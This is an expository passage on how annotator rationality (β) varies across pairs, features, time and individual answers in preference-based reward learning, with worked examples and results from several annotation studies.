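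Suppose an annotator has a β of 2 on short answers and 0.2 on long reports. If two reports are two units apart, the annotator picks the better one 60% of the time. A learner that uses β = 2 and is given the size of the gap, but not which report is better, assigns a 98% probability to the chosen report being better after one answer, when it should assign 60%. If it has to estimate the gap as well, still using β = 2, its estimate after many such answers will be only 0.2 units.

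This error can reverse a ranking. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and most answers favour the better option in every pair.

| Pair | True gap | β | Pick the better option | Prediction of the one-β fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The standard model with one β fits rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. It ranks B first because B's advantage over C is easier to see than A's, even though A's is larger. Collecting more answers doesn't correct the ranking, because these rewards are already the best fit to the exact percentages.

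Comparing three items, A, B and C, in pairs can reveal the problem. If β were the same for every pair, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C would equal those of A over C. Here the first two add up to 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing proves that the log-odds must sum to zero around every loop for a single set of rewards to fit all the pairs exactly. This test requires many answers to each pair, but it detects problems that a search for contradictory choices would miss, since the majority choices in this example never contradict one another.

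Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena. Loops that failed to cancel accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The evidence weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Uneven attention could explain the result, but so could differences in taste, because the votes pool many people and questions. The misfit is also tiny, about 0.003 bits per vote.

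Passing the test doesn't show that the fitted rewards are right, since a consistent bias towards longer answers also cancels around every loop. Xing also proves that if β can differ from pair to pair and there are no defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair fit the data perfectly. With defaults, any rewards fit the data perfectly, even if they disagree with the majority.

Information beyond the answers is therefore necessary, and Xing suggests response times. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the widest gaps, so response times carried information about the size of the gap that single answers did not. Xing hopes response times could also distinguish a near-tie from a wide gap that annotators failed to notice. The bar judgments don't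 test this because the differences were in plain view, whereas someone who misses a hidden error may answer quickly or after a long search. Effort doesn't guarantee agreement either, since annotators in *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for the physical realism of generated videos, spent the longest on the videos they disagreed about most.

A more direct test changes how closely annotators examine the answers. A company can repeat a pair that split annotators' choices evenly, adding a fact-checker's notes. The choices should remain evenly split if the two answers are equally good, and shift to one side if the notes reveal a real difference. The company can also plant the same factual error in short answers and long ones. If an annotator picks the correct version 92% of the time when the answers are short and 60% when they are long, their β is about one-sixth as large for the long answers, assuming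 the error matters equally in both.

### Features that annotators overlook

Annotators may also judge some aspects of an option carefully and ignore others. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people comparing answers to clinical cases favoured longer answers, and that their preferences were negatively associated with the qualities that matter for safety. This held for short and long case descriptions.

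If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each feature l can have its own β, and the log-odds become

Σ_l β_l w_l ψ_l,

where w_l is the feature's weight and ψ_l is the difference between the two options on that feature. The answers determine only the products β_l w_l. With one β for all features, this ambiguity affects only the length of the weight vector, which a learner can usually ignore. With several, it also affects the direction. Suppose an annotator cares equally about keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop and away from people, but has a β of 2 for the laptop and 0.2 for people. The learner will conclude that the laptop matters ten times as much.

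*Asking Smarter Questions* gives every query a vector of β values, one per feature. The robot starts with a person's demonstrations and a diagnosis of which features the person neglected in them. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. This corrected belief is called the informed prior. The robot can also tell the person which neglected features to focus on. It then assumes the person attends only to those features, so it sets β to zero for the rest.

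In simulations, the informed prior yielded 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. These versions used the same β for every feature, so the gains support the prior but not the vector of β values. Explanations made little difference when the person had neglected two features. When the person had neglected only one, explanations helped at first, but performance then declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the rest.

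The evidence for explanations comes mainly from a study of 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. Both the informed prior and the explanations led to better rewards, and each worked better with the other. People found questions with explanations easier to answer, although one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features and assumed the β values.

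A learner could estimate β for each feature by asking about pairs that differ only in that feature, with and without an explanation that names it. If the explanation raises the share of answers that pick the better option from 55% to 88%, the log-odds rise from 0.2 to 2, which suggests that β for that feature was a tenth as large without the explanation as with it. This estimate will be too low if the explanation also makes people exaggerate how much the feature matters.

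### Changes during the work

Annotators get tired, and they also get better with practice. A β measured at the start is too high for later answers if fatigue dominates, and too low if learning does.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 small images. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the images to the second. If everyone had been steadily 95% accurate, chance would have produced only one or two such drops. Harder images don't explain the drops either, because other people stayed accurate on the same images.

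Nine of the 18 annotators passed the attention checks. One of them fell to about 15% accuracy for roughly 20 images and then recovered. With one check for every 20 images, a lapse that short will usually affect only one check, and this annotator passed nine out of ten. Trivial checks reveal little about β, so they can also miss a gradual decline.

Experts' accuracy can drift too. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

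Fatigue is harder to find in short surveys. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, reviewed studies of choice experiments and found contradictory results. Several studies reported that people became more consistent over the first six to ten questions, and some of these reported fatigue afterwards. Another found that answers to the last of its 16 questions were the most reliable. Hess, Hensher and Daly then fitted a separate scale, the counterpart of β, to each question position in several surveys of up to 16 questions, and found no clear downward trend. However, the relative importance of the attributes did change with position, and adjusting β cannot correct for that.

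*Balancing the rota* found a similar result among nurses who answered 12 questions about shift patterns. Their aversion to losing whole weekends grew as they went along, while their views on pay and night work stayed fairly stable. The study could not establish whether the nurses were tired, answering strategically or becoming clearer about what they wanted.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana over several weeks. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, a sign of inattention. Neither the students' speed nor the length of the tweets explained the decline.

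Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement, which was 98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The delay itself may not have lowered agreement. The delays were longest in the later batches, when the students were also busier and perhaps more tired, and students who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together. Without repeated questions, it is also unclear whether each student became noisier or their standards drifted apart.

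In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, partly by whether they found them annoying, and saw 80 of the items a second time, mixed in with the rest. The first annotator repeated their original label on 61 of these and the second on 67. Noise should change labels about equally in both directions, while a drifting standard should change them mostly in one. The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away. The repeats therefore gave no sign of drift, though with so few switches only a large drift would have been detectable. The second annotator's overall rate of "annoying" labels, however, rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days.

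Calibration queries should therefore be spread through the whole session in random order. If the hardest questions always come last, the learner can't separate the effects of fatigue and difficulty. To distinguish a halving of one annotator's β from chance, the learner needs about 36 anchors in each half of the session, even at ideal difficulty. Pooling data from many annotators reveals a common trend with far fewer questions per annotator, but it doesn't reveal a sharp drop in one annotator's reliability.

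### Telling noise from disagreement

Annotators who disagree with the majority can look noisy, as with the minority annotators whose estimated β was too low. Suppose all pairs are equally hard and a typical annotator picks the better option 90% of the time. A careless annotator has the same preferences but picks the better option only 70% of the time. A dissenter follows their own preferences 90% of the time, but those preferences are the opposite of the others' on a quarter of the pairs.

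| Annotator | Agrees with the fitted reward | Agrees with a typical annotator | Agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Careless | 70% | 66% | 58% |
| Dissenting | 70% | 66% | 82% |

The first two columns are identical for the careless annotator and the dissenter, so shared comparisons alone would give both the same β, which is 61% too low for the dissenter. Repeated queries separate them, because over 50 repeats the careless annotator should match about 29 times and the dissenter about 41. A cut-off of 36 matches would misclassify each of them about 3% of the time.

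The two kinds of query together also measure how much two people disagree. As before, let C_ij be twice the agreement rate of annotators i and j, minus one, and let C_ii be the same for annotator i's own repeats. If the two want opposite things on a share s of the pairs, then

C_ij = (1 − 2s) √(C_ii C_jj).

For the dissenter and a typical annotator, C_ij is 0.32 and both values from repeats are 0.64, so 1 − 2s is 0.5 and s is 25%. For the careless annotator and a typical one, the repeats give √(0.16 × 0.64) = 0.32, which equals C_ij, so s is zero. If two people find different pairs hard, s will be above zero even when they want the same things.

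Disagreement and noise often occur together. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people answered difficult moral scenarios less consistently than easy ones, and agreed less with one another on the scenarios where their own answers were less stable. Treating all disagreement on such scenarios as a conflict of values would therefore overstate the conflict.

Modelling a dissenter requires a separate reward function, not a lower β. But the dissenter may only be reading the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Repeating queries cannot detect such differences, so the company has to ask annotators what they took the word to mean.

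### Answers without a settled preference

Sometimes an annotator has no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once on a 100-point scale, and counted a person's ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs of ratings | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
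| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

In PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

The overall figures are hard to interpret. The rate of 56.4% in PRISM can be so far above 19.9% only if people with many similar pairs were much more consistent than the rest, or if the median leaves out people who were never inconsistent. In PluriHarms, one request really was more harmful than the other in more than half of the rating pairs, so a gap of 15 points may be correct. Of the 281 rating pairs with equivalent requests, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The PluriHarms figures also come from ratings rather than comparisons, and someone who scores everything 20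 points higher one day than the next would still choose the same answer from a pair.

If comparisons show the same pattern, a single β per annotator will be too high for some questions and too low for others. Suppose someone guesses at random on half of the questions and picks the better option 95% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy of 72.5% gives log-odds of 0.97, but the true values for the two halves are 0 and 2.9. The learner will give weight to the random guesses, which should have none, and give the other answers about a third of the weight they should have. Repeating some questions of each type, both word for word and reworded, would show where β needs to differ.

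Giving inconsistent annotators less weight can change what a system learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this link, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a prior for β based on them would have helped little here.

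### A separate β for every answer

The furthest departure from one β per annotator is one β per answer. A single answer cannot determine its own β, so Horter and colleagues use a language model's judgment. The model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

β = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. An answer that looks unbiased gets a β near 1, and one that looks biased gets a β near 0.

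Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases. In one classic example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. For each question, they simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these preferences, a language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to about 1.7%, while training with a separate β for each answer raised it to 67.6%.

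No fixed β could have helped, because giving every answer the same weight leaves biased answers in a three-to-one majority. The fitted reward favours the right answer only if right answers get more than three times the β of biased ones. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for every bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four biases where the judge did little better than chance.

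The method also needs some questions with known right answers, which Horter and colleagues used to choose t and k. On the larger dataset, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to get the direction backwards.

This β is a weight and does not describe how people choose. It depends on which answer the annotator gave, so the probabilities of the two answers no longer add up to 1. If the options are one unit apart in reward and β is 0.9 for the better answer and 0.1 for the worse one, the probabilities add up to 1.19. Repeated queries therefore cannot measure or check this β.

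Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they want. They defend the method by saying it targets only biases that psychologists have documented for decades. Their test questions also had right answers. On questions of taste, a judge could mistake an unusual preference for a bias and give it a β near zero, with no answer key to reveal the mistake.
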